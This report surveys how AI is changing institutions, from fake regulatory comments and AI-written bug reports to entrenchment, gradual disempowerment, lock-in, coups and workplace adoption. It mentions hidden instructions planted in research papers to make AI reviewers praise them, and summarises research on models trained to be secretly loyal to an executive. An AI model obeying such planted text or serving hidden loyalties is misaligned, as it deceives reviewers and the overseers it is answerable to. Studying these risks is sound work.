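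Regulators were receiving fake public comments in bulk before AI chatbots were widely used. In 2017, the US communications regulator received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, and that one college student had generated more than 7 million. An agency can discard identical comments in bulk, but AI can word each fake comment differently, so an agency that tries to filter them out risks discarding real ones too.

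### Research papers, bug reports and cover letters

A carefully written paper or letter also suggested to reviewers that its author was competent and serious, because it took effort to write. That signal disappears when anyone can produce one in a minute.

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) examines about 2.1 million research papers posted online before formal review. It estimates when each author began using AI from signs of AI writing in their abstracts, then compares their output before and after. Authors who adopted AI then posted about a third more papers in one large archive and over half more in two others. AI did not necessarily cause the whole increase, because some authors may have turned to it when they were already about to publish more. More complex writing went with a better chance of journal publication among papers without signs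 of AI, but with a worse chance among papers that had them.

Reviewers use AI too. In November 2025 Pangram, the company whose detector Shah and Levy used, estimated that about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, were written entirely by AI. Conferences still send each paper to several reviewers, but authors may be getting a chatbot's opinion, which they could have asked for themselves.

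Software security had a similar problem. The curl project, which develops a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. More than 15 percent of reports had once described a real flaw, but in 2025 the figure fell below 5 percent as people sent in reports that AI had invented. Volunteers then had to read at least 20 reports, on average, to find a real flaw, up from about seven. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

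In 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find possible problems in curl, and the list he sent the project led to about 50 fixes. Rogers used the tools well, whereas many people seeking rewards did not check their claims. More capable AI should reduce the number of false reports, but volunteers would still have to repair every real flaw it found.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measures the loss of a signal most directly. It studies applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs, and scores how closely each cover letter matched the job description. Before AI writing tools arrived, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored letters, and those letters helped predict who would do the job well. Afterwards, employers no longer valued them. Galdin and Silbert also used a model of the market to simulate what would happen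 if letters revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, because other employers can also use interviews and references.

### How institutions respond

A fee can limit applications, as the effort of preparing them did before AI, but it favors wealthy applicants rather than persistent ones. The $405 charge for a federal lawsuit did not prevent the recent surge. A higher fee might, while excluding some of the people who most need a court. An institution could instead take a deposit and return it unless the application was frivolous. That would be absorption, since the same people could still apply under much the same rules. A fee that kept poor people out of court altogether would cause loss of function for them, even if the court dealt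 quickly with everyone else.

Identity checks make it possible to limit how much each person submits. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, decided in 2025 to accept no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher, after one had sent in more than 40 in a single round. Such limits are another form of absorption, and they work well when a few people send most of the extra submissions. They would do little for federal courts if the extra cases come from many people who each sue once. Filings without lawyers have passed their previous record in all but six states, which suggests that the increase does not come from a handful of prolific litigants.

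Some people want AI companies to be held partly responsible. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped a woman reopen a settled case and flood the court with frivolous filings. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a person and does not practise law. Kim also describes a New York bill to stop chatbots from posing as lawyers. If such measures led companies to make their chatbots refuse legal questions, court caseloads might return to their old level, but people without lawyers would lose the chatbots' help.

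An institution can also give its reviewers AI. It absorbs the technology if AI sorts the applications and a person with enough time still makes and explains the decisions, but it loses its function if staff approve whatever the system recommends, as Hartzog and Silbey fear. Applicants can also learn to manipulate an AI reviewer. In 2025, Nikkei reporters found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions that told AI to review them favourably.

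If the queues remain long, people who can afford private arbitration may use it instead. Arbitrators would then displace the court in those cases, though the court's workload might also fall enough for it to serve everyone else.

Admitting only people whom insiders vouch for is the response most likely to lead to entrenchment. In January 2026, the main preprint server for physics and computer science began requiring most new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Before then, a university email address had often been enough. An employer who no longer trusts cover letters can hire people whom current staff recommend. Both methods reduce the number of applications with little effort, but newcomers then need approval from insiders, who may not want to admit their critics or competitors.

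## How could AI entrench institutions and the people who run them?

Endorsement rules are meant to keep queues short, but they also protect insiders. AI could also entrench the people who run institutions more directly, by giving established companies a lead that newcomers cannot close or by making leaders less dependent on workers, voters and soldiers. Some of these effects are possible with AI that companies can already buy, but others would require AI that can do nearly every job.

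### The advantages of being large already

Suppose an established bank with 10 million customers and a start-up with 100,000 rent the same AI model to handle loan applications. Each must spend $5 million to test the model, connect it to its records and satisfy the regulator, and each then saves $1 per customer a year. The established bank recovers its money in six months, but the start-up would need 50 years. The established bank also has decades of lending records to test the model on. Economists call such advantages complementary assets, because a new technology is worth more to a company that has them.

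The most detailed evidence that AI favours large companies predates chatbots. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used CVs and job advertisements to estimate how many AI specialists American listed companies outside the technology sector employed between 2010 and 2018. Sales grew about 20 percent more for each standard deviation increase in a company's share of AI workers, and this link was much stronger among companies that were already large. The largest company in an industry also gained 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points of market share for each standard deviation increase in the industry's AI investment.

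Successful companies might have had more money to spend on AI. To test this, Babina and colleagues looked at companies that had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research, which later made it easier for them to hire specialists. These companies also grew faster, which suggests that AI caused some of the growth. The comparison between industries is weaker evidence, since industries that invested in AI may have differed in other ways.

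Companies at that time had to hire scarce specialists, but a small firm can now subscribe to a finished product. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) found in *AI and Productivity* that companies that installed AI products went on to file more patents than companies that did not. These gains were not concentrated among larger firms. Patents are a poor guide to market share, but the result suggests that size may matter less when companies can buy AI ready-made.

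The companies that supply AI could become entrenched too. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that new challengers had changed the industry less than it seemed. Two of the most prominent, OpenAI and Anthropic, depended on backing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which already had computing power, data and customers. The institute also called the industry's power inflated and open to disruption, because AI companies were losing money on an expensive product.

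Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit what these suppliers can charge. They help the start-up bank much less, since it would still lack customers and lending records. If AI became free, those assets would matter even more, because they would be the main remaining difference between the two banks. Rules that let customers take their data to a competitor address this disadvantage more directly, and Babina and colleagues cite evidence from financial services that such rules encourage new firms to enter.

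Competition law can also help, but it works slowly. An American judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, almost four years after the government sued. In 2025 the judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors but let it keep its Chrome browser. Another judge rejected the government's case against Meta that November.

### Headquarters and local knowledge

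Leaders often have to leave decisions to subordinates who know things they don't. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that this made central economic planning impossible, because nobody could gather everything that shopkeepers and factory managers knew about their own circumstances. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case because it can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and process far more information than any manager can.

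In one model, a company has a headquarters and several local managers, like a chain of cafés. Whoever owns a café has a stronger reason to put effort into it. A manager who owns her café can keep earning from what she has learned about the neighbourhood even if she falls out with headquarters. But headquarters can coordinate the cafés, which makes everybody's effort more valuable. If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, the best arrangement in the model is always for her to own the café.

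Once headquarters can obtain that knowledge, the answer depends on four quantities. There are *N* cafés, and headquarters can follow *K* of them closely. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by *λ*, and *α* is the share of that value, before coordination, that she could produce without headquarters. Central ownership is more efficient whenever

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

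In an example with ten cafés, each manager could produce a fifth of the value alone, so *α* is 0.2. If headquarters can follow only four cafés, the formula guarantees that central ownership is better when coordination makes effort more than 3.1 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters follow all ten, that threshold falls to about 1.24. Central ownership could also be better below these thresholds, because the formula gives only a sufficient condition.

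Retailers began moving decisions from shops to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s, headquarters at the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Information technology was only one cause, as cheap imports and mergers also favoured large chains.

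Centralisation entrenches headquarters against the people below it. A café manager who alone understands her neighbourhood can bargain for better pay or resist a bad policy, because headquarters would lose her knowledge if she left. When software holds that knowledge, headquarters can replace her within a week. Officials in a regional office could lose the same protection against a minister. Weizenbaum thought computers had similarly helped military commanders keep control at the centre. But centralisation does not necessarily make the institution itself harder to change. A new chief executive could reform a centralised chain faster, since every café would follow the new instructions.

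AI could also give local operators knowledge that headquarters now holds. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that much of the expertise in a franchise sits at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while local staff follow a manual. AI could give a café owner the demand forecasts that once required a corporate department, and the owner might then leave the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it at developing new ideas. The owner's independence would require competing AI suppliers, because an owner who could get AI from only one company would depend on that company instead of the chain.

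Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local. AI may have too little data on rare situations, and merger rules, licensing and privacy law can prevent centralisation even where it would be efficient. They expect the technical limits to shrink as AI improves, so keeping decisions local would depend more on the legal limits.

### If money could buy talent

People without wealth have usually risen by selling their work or their ideas. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), the essayist Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, argues that AI could close this route if it can do almost all paid work better or more cheaply than people. Capital, which includes factories and data centres as well as money, could then replace labour almost everywhere.

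Even very rich people struggle to hire outstanding talent today. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX began, and for most of its history it had much more funding, but SpaceX still overtook it by a wide margin. Laine attributes this to SpaceX's talent and intense culture. Talent is scarce, rich investors struggle to recognise it in fields they don't understand, and the best people often care more about a project than a salary. AI workers would remove these difficulties, because anyone who could afford the computing power could copy the best of them. An investor might fund hundreds of start-ups run entirely by AI without having to pick founders.

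Wages matter for social mobility because people with little wealth can save from them and narrow the gap with the rich. Suppose one person has 1,000,000 and another has 10,000, and both earn 10 percent a year on their savings. After ten years the first has about 2.6 million and the second about 26,000, so the first is still 100 times richer. If the second person also saves 20,000 a year from a job, they end up with about 345,000, and the first person is only 7.5 times richer. Without wages, the gap closes only if the rich spend more, invest worse or pay more tax.

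A basic income paid by the state could prevent poverty without restoring this route. In Laine's hopeful scenario, society resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone lives well, but a family's position depends on what its ancestors owned when AI replaced labour. Politics might remain more open than business or science, because people may insist on human politicians.

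Current AI arguably has the opposite effect. Laine agrees that it has made starting a company easier, since a small team can do more without hiring. If the argument is right, this effect will reverse at some point, when AI starts replacing founders instead of helping them.

Even after that reversal, today's rich might not keep their position. As in Patel's automated firms, talent that everyone can copy gives nobody an advantage, so profits go to whoever owns something that is still scarce, such as electricity, land near a power station or permission to build. A family whose fortune is in office blocks or a law firm could lose most of it, as many landowners did during industrialisation because they owned the wrong kind of capital. AI could therefore make it harder for people without wealth to rise, while also changing which wealthy people have power.

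Governments could also tax and redistribute the gains. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) classify the main proposals and point out that inequality could rise sharply even if many well-paid jobs survived, because a larger share of income would go to owners of capital. Laine doubts that redistribution would go far, citing the historian Walter Scheidel's finding that large reductions in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague. But those cases come from economies in which most people worked for a living. Voters with no wages and no prospect of any would have a much stronger reason to demand a share of capital, provided their votes still counted.

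### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could weaken people's influence over institutions, including the influence of their votes. They start from the claim that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well at present. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary, since companies need staff, ideas need people to spread them and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over these roles, institutions could keep running while serving people less and less, even if no AI system rebelled and nobody intended the result.

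If companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, wages would make up less of total income, so what ordinary people want to buy would have less effect on what companies produce. Owners could still direct production, but an owner who insisted on checking every decision would lose money to one who left decisions to AI. Eventually much of the economy could consist of AI-run companies supplying one another, and people might be unable to afford land or energy that those companies also wanted.

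Culture would change as AI produced more of what people read and watch, and as many people discussed it with AI companions. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, which somewhat limits how harmful they can be, because a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out. That limit would weaken if AI systems could develop and spread ideas among themselves. People might also accept arrangements that harmed them because the most persuasive voices in their lives favoured those arrangements.

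A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' prosperity. It could staff its offices, police and army with AI, so strikes and mutinies would no longer threaten it. Elections might continue, but officials would have less reason to fear the public's response if they ignored the results. Laine argues that since the industrial revolution, strong states have needed educated workers and a prosperous middle class, which has given rulers a selfish reason to provide schools and some freedom.

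Kulveit and colleagues think problems in the economy, government and culture would make each other worse. People now use one of these systems to correct another, for example by voting for laws that restrain companies or by campaigning to change what voters think. But AI companies with large profits could pay for lobbying and persuasion, a government that relied on their taxes would hesitate to regulate them, and people in a culture shaped by AI might see nothing wrong with this. A country that resisted could fall behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to influence their future, and might even be unable to get what they need to survive.

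Such institutions would combine two of this report's outcomes, loss of function and entrenchment. Parliament would still sit and companies would still hold annual meetings, but neither would do much for people, and people could not force them to.

The argument depends on how much of people's influence comes from being needed. Pensioners are a difficult case for it. Most no longer work or serve as soldiers, yet in many democracies they are among the groups politicians most fear to offend, because they vote in large numbers. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered its oil, and its citizens kept control of the revenue. These examples show that rights can outlast the economic reasons for granting them. They don't settle the matter, because no modern state has yet been able to do without nearly all of its people. Norway still needs nurses and police officers, and pensioners live among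 workers who expect to retire one day.

The claim that ordinary people have influence now is also open to dispute. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that American policy follows the preferences of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. If ordinary people already have little influence, they would lose less to AI than *Gradual Disempowerment* implies, but they would also have less power to prevent the loss.

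People would still have most of their influence when gradual disempowerment began, and they might use it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of this process assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Millions of newly unemployed voters might interrupt that progress by electing a government that taxed or restricted AI. Disempowerment would have to be slow enough not to provoke them, or quick enough to finish before they could organise. The main reason to doubt that voters would succeed is competition between countries, since each government would fear restricting AI alone.

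Another reply is that owners would remain in charge even if workers did not. AI managers could work entirely in their shareholders' interest, and if most people held shares, humanity could live off the profits. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* describes this hope but argues that it will not come true by default in a competitive AI economy. Patel also worries that shareholders could not supervise AI managers. But shareholders could have their own AI advisers, which would make them stronger than they are now if the advisers were honest. The reply therefore depends on whether developers learn to make AI reliably serve the person it works for, and it offers little to people who own nothing.

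### Goals that never change

Even entrenched institutions today eventually change, because their leaders die, successors disagree about what the founders meant, staff ignore orders they dislike, and sometimes an enemy conquers the country. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI could remove most of these causes of change. They concluded that an institution run by AGI could probably pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

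The founders would begin by recording in detail what they wanted. A written constitution needs judges to interpret it, and their interpretations change over time. An AGI trained on the founders' views could answer new questions as the founders would have, and it would not age. The institution would keep many copies in different places and compare them regularly. If each of three copies had a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and these failures were independent, two or more would be corrupted in the same year about 0.03 percent of the time. The institution could use the other two copies to repair a single corrupted one, and keeping more copies would make a joint failure even rarer. AGI would also do the institution's work, so there would be no human staff to rebel.

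Copying protects only against errors that arise later. If the founders' AGI had misunderstood them from the start, every copy would misunderstand them in the same way. Developers still lack reliable ways to make AI pursue the goals they intend, so what they could build now falls well short of what the argument requires. The institution would also have to be safe from rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a case where most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. Without such an agreement, another country's AGI could attack or outgrow it.

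Lasting goals can be good. Many constitutions make it hard to abolish elections or to take away minorities' rights, and AGI might protect such rules better than courts can. But a generation that made its values permanent would make its mistakes permanent too. If a government had been able to do this in 1750, it might have preserved slavery forever.

### Seizing power with few accomplices

Coups and dictatorships need the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to occupy the streets, officials have to carry out orders and engineers have to keep the power on, and any of them can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country without that cooperation, even an established democracy.

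AI systems in the army and government might obey whoever is in charge, even when the orders are illegal. A president whose soldiers would refuse to arrest members of parliament could order machines to do it instead. An executive at an AI company might also train a model to be secretly loyal to that executive, and the model could pass that loyalty on to successors it helped build. The army might then adopt the model without knowing whom it would obey in a crisis. A small group could also gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI, perhaps inside a laboratory or a secret government project, and use it to plan a takeover, break into computer systems or design weapons that nobody else could match.

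Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. They want governments to require military AI to obey the law, and they want several groups to have access to powerful systems so that none gets far ahead. A country could also buy its military AI from competing suppliers and have different bodies control it, so that anyone using one body's systems to attempt a coup would have to defeat or win over the other bodies.

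This last safeguard relies on rivalry between elites, which has often restrained rulers. Generals, judges, regional governors and rich business owners all have something to lose if one person takes complete control, and they would have AI of their own. They can best restrain a ruler when nobody's AI is much better than the rest. Rivals would usually have time to catch up if progress stayed steady, but if AI research accelerated sharply, someone with a lead of a few months could become powerful enough to overcome everyone else.

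Laine is less certain that AI makes coups easier. An army of machines could act with the agreement of fewer people, which helps someone at the top. But programmers could also build limits on the army's use into its software, and these might restrain a rebellious general better than custom does. Much would depend on who could change the software.

An elected leader can also weaken democracy gradually, by putting supporters in charge of courts, broadcasters and the electoral commission. AI could help by watching opponents and by replacing civil servants who would have objected or told a journalist. This kind of takeover requires less capable AI than a coup does, because each step is small and many people go along with it.

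### What forecasters expect for democracy

Forecasters have quantified part of this risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Panelists forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. Two are now, China and Russia. Both the median expert and the median superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, expected the number to stay at about two.

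The survey also included a scenario in which AI progresses so rapidly that by 2030 it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. In that scenario, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that at least four of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, and a 5 percent chance that at least five would be. If the ten largest economies stayed the same, reaching four would mean that two of the eight democracies among them, which include the United States, India and Germany, had become authoritarian. Forecasters who gave high probabilities argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

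A one-in-four chance is high for countries that have mostly been democracies for generations. But it does not show how much risk AI adds, because the forecast of about two is a central estimate, while the 25 percent is the chance of an unusually bad outcome. The experts would presumably have given some chance of four authoritarian countries even without rapid progress. The survey also measures something narrower than entrenchment, because the index has a "hybrid" category between democracy and authoritarian rule, and a government could rig courts and harass journalists without changing the count. Nor does the count measure how hard a government is to remove, since an authoritarian government can fall within a few years and a ruling party can be almost impossible to remove even in a democracy.

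### How much could happen with today's AI?

The mechanisms make very different demands on the technology.

| Mechanism | AI it requires |
|---|---|
| Established companies gain most from AI | Present systems |
| Headquarters takes over local decisions | Present systems for routine decisions, better ones for rare cases |
| An elected leader weakens democracy gradually | Present systems, for surveillance and propaganda |
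| Newcomers can no longer rise through work | AI that does most paid work |
| Institutions stop needing people | AI that does most paid work, including policing and defence |
| A small group seizes power without many accomplices | AI that can replace soldiers and officials, or weapons far beyond those of rivals |
| An institution keeps its goals for ever | AGI that reliably pursues the goals its founders gave it |

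The mechanisms that depend on AI doing most paid work would not necessarily strengthen in proportion to the number of jobs it takes. Suppose a government pays its staff and pensioners through an office of 1,000 people, and AI replaces 950 of them. If the remaining 50 do work that AI cannot, they can stop every payment by striking, which previously would have required hundreds of their colleagues to strike too. Their leverage could therefore grow as automation advances, then disappear once AI can do their work too.

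While the government still needed their cooperation, people might wrongly conclude that AI had left their influence intact. This period would also be their best opportunity to secure that influence. They could demand shares in AI companies, stronger constitutional rights or human command of the police. Laine urges people to do this early, because a state that no longer needed them would keep its promises only out of benevolence.

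## What has AI changed so far in firms, professions and government?

By late 2026, between 40 and 53 percent of American workers used AI for their jobs at least occasionally, depending on the survey. Most used it for a small part of the week. At the start of 2026, about nine in ten executives in four rich countries said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms. AI has changed some activities much more, including simple prescriptions in Utah and a hobby whose projects once took teams of volunteers years.

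### How many people use AI?

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* measures the use of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, among working-age Americans. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* covers employees. Gallup also ran a two-year study with two other organisations, and Chalfant (2026) reported the results in October in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*. Other polls cover all adults, whether or not they work. The research group Epoch AI commissions one from the polling company Ipsos, and Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* compares two waves of that poll. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) also covers all adults.

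| Survey | People and date | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard University | Workers aged 18 to 64, August 2026 | Any use of generative AI for the job | 40.5% |
| Gallup | Employees aged 18 and over, August 2026 | How often they use AI in their role | 16% daily, 32% a few times a week or more, 53% a few times a year or more |
| Gallup's joint study, in Chalfant | Employees, published October 2026 | Use of AI at work | 28% at least weekly, 54% not at all |
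| Epoch AI and Ipsos, in Edelman | All adults, March and August 2026 | Use on at least six days a week | 8% in March, 19% in August |
| Pew Research Center | All adults, February 2026 | How often they use chatbots | 24% daily, 51% never |

The two polls of all adults differ by a factor of three on daily use at the start of 2026. Pew asked people how often they use chatbots, and 24 percent chose "about once a day" or more. About two weeks later, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 adults on how many days they had used AI in the past week, and only 8 percent said six or seven. Some people who say they use chatbots daily may skip weekends, which could explain part of the gap. The level of daily use is therefore uncertain, but the rise from 8 to 19 percent is far larger than the March poll's 2.2-point margin of error.

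That rise probably came mostly from existing users using AI more often outside work. The share of working-age adults who used generative AI at all barely changed over the summer, and Gallup's figure for daily use at work rose only from 15 to 16 percent between the second quarter and August. The comparison will be hard to extend because Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) changed the scale in October, making "5 or more days" the top answer.

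Use at work may even have fallen over the summer. In May, 45.2 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs and spent 6.3 percent of all work hours using it, according to Harvard tracker data reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026). By August the figures were 40.5 percent and 5.3 percent. About two thirds of the drop in hours came from a fall in the number of users, since the share of the week each user spent on AI fell only slightly, from about 14 percent to 13.

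The reason for the fall is unclear. The tracker has surveyed more than 40,000 people in nine waves, so a drop of almost five points is unlikely to be chance alone. The time of year might matter, since teachers and many office workers are on holiday in August, and Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* does not adjust the series for the seasons. Comparing the same month across years avoids that problem. Use at work rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 40.5 percent in August 2026, which is steady but not explosive growth.

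Surveys of firms differ even more than surveys of people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) gives three figures for late 2025: 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at a firm that used AI. All three can be true because most firms are small. Suppose 82 firms have 5 workers each and don't use AI, while 18 firms have 80 workers each and do. Then 18 percent of firms use AI, but they employ 1,440 of the 1,850 workers, or 78 percent. If just over half of those 1,440 workers use generative AI, that is 41 percent of all workers.

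Estimates of AI adoption also depend on how the survey question is worded. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, so a bakery that used it only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. Under that wording, the bureau's survey at one stage put adoption at 5 to 7 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the gap between such figures and those for workers to measurement. With the newer Census questions, roughly 20 percent of businesses report using AI, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. Most of the others say AI doesn't apply to what they do.

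### Many users, few redesigned jobs

The share of people who use AI is a poor guide to what they use it for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured this by asking nearly 14,000 American workers about their tasks between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation, according to a government database, and marked the ones they performed and then the ones AI helped them with.

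Bick and colleagues describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that in fewer than 3 percent of tasks, more than half of the people doing the task used AI, and that the share did not exceed 70 percent for any task. Even in the occupations with the most AI use, people used it for different parts of the job.

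Some workers use AI while colleagues with the same duties don't. This suggests that individuals are fitting AI into existing roles, much as early factory owners attached an electric motor to the old shafts. If employers had rebuilt jobs around AI, nearly everyone doing a redesigned task would use it. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference in use. Experience explains more, since people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. This suggests that use will deepen as more people gain experience.

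Rules and responsibility seem to limit the use of AI in some occupations. A common method of predicting which jobs AI could affect implied that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8 percent did. They handle confidential records, and mistakes have serious consequences. By contrast, 70.9 percent of special education teachers used AI, about twice the predicted rate, perhaps because they have more freedom in how they plan lessons and write reports. These differences fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety concerns and rules slow adoption, although secretaries may also have had less training with the software.

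Chatbot logs don't depend on workers' memories, as surveys do, but they usually omit the user's occupation. A lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper therefore look alike in the log. More than 15 percent of OpenAI's chats fell into the category "edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 percent of workers have an occupation in which that counts as a separate task. When Bick and colleagues compared their survey with analyses of chats from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, no two of the four sources agreed closely about which tasks people use AI for.

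### What executives and employees notice

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, using the same questions for all of them. On average, 69 percent of their firms used AI, most often to generate text. More than 90 percent of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent said it had not affected sales per employee. The executives typically ran the company or its finances, and used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

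The executives expected more from the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. This would still be a modest change, since a company of 1,000 people would lose seven jobs over the three years. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

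The lack of measured effects does not rule out real time savings. The Harvard tracker estimates that generative AI saved 2.1 percent of all work hours in August 2026, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week when averaged across users and non-users. If workers used all of that time to produce more, a firm's output would rise by about 2 percent, which an executive would struggle to distinguish from ordinary changes in sales. The increase could be smaller, because workers may spend some of the saved time on breaks.

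Yotzov and colleagues collected their answers before the AI agents of 2026 appeared, so later evidence matters more. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, August 2026) reported that executives at American firms saw productivity gains, mainly through new products and higher demand, but that measured gains lagged behind perceived ones. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* covers businesses in part of the American Midwest and South. Most expected AI to change their staffing little or not at all over the next year, and those that used AI tended to produce more with their existing staff.

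*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares whole industries in Europe and the United States. Industries that used more AI had faster productivity growth in recent years, but AI may not have been the cause, since industries that were already growing may have adopted it first. The paper found no clear link between AI use and employment.

Employees describe a similar pattern. In organisations that had introduced AI, 65 percent of employees told Gallup in May 2026 that it had improved their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most saw no change in how much they collaborated. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI users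 are more likely to already hold good jobs, so the benefits also went disproportionately to people who were already doing well.

People can usually say whether they have used a chatbot this week, but they are poor judges of how much time it saved. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had actually made them 19 percent slower, though the tools have improved a great deal since.

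Surveys of this kind also tend to miss displacement. Workers can report that AI helps with a task, but once AI does the task alone, no worker is left to report it. Executives can report only on firms that still exist, and they may see sales fall without knowing that customers have started using a chatbot instead. The surveys are good evidence that most workplaces have absorbed AI so far, but finding out whether something else has taken over an institution's work requires looking at particular cases.

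### Prescriptions in Utah

Only licensed professionals may prescribe medicines in the United States, but Utah has begun to make exceptions for AI. In January 2026 the state started a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Doctors had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The AI had few decisions to make, because a renewal continues a treatment that a doctor has already chosen.

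A second pilot, which began on 5 October, goes further by letting an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI chooses from a short list of medicines applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

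Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If none of them suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170, at 95 percent confidence. That might be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely cause serious reactions. A pilot for blood thinners would need many more patients before doctors stopped checking each one.

Both pilots keep AI within the existing medical system. The state gives permission, physicians supervise, and the prescription is still a legal document that a pharmacist can refuse to fill. But AI has replaced the doctor's decision in a few simple cases. Once the acne pilot reaches its last stage, most patients will get a prescription that no doctor has seen. If Utah extended this arrangement to one condition after another, doctors could lose much of their routine work without any law abolishing their monopoly.

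Utah expanded its use of AI from prescription renewals to new prescriptions in nine months, which is some evidence against the expectation that rules will hold AI back for decades. But the state chose some of the easiest cases in medicine, and it can end a pilot more easily than it could repeal a law. Utah's program of looser rules for legal services also grew quickly, until the state's supreme court tightened the rules.

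### A hobby that AI took over

Companies sell video games as machine code, which people cannot easily read. Some hobbyists rebuild the source code that the programmers wrote, to study the game, repair it or run it on new machines. They write a piece of code, convert it to machine code and check whether it matches the original exactly. A single game used to take a team of volunteers years.

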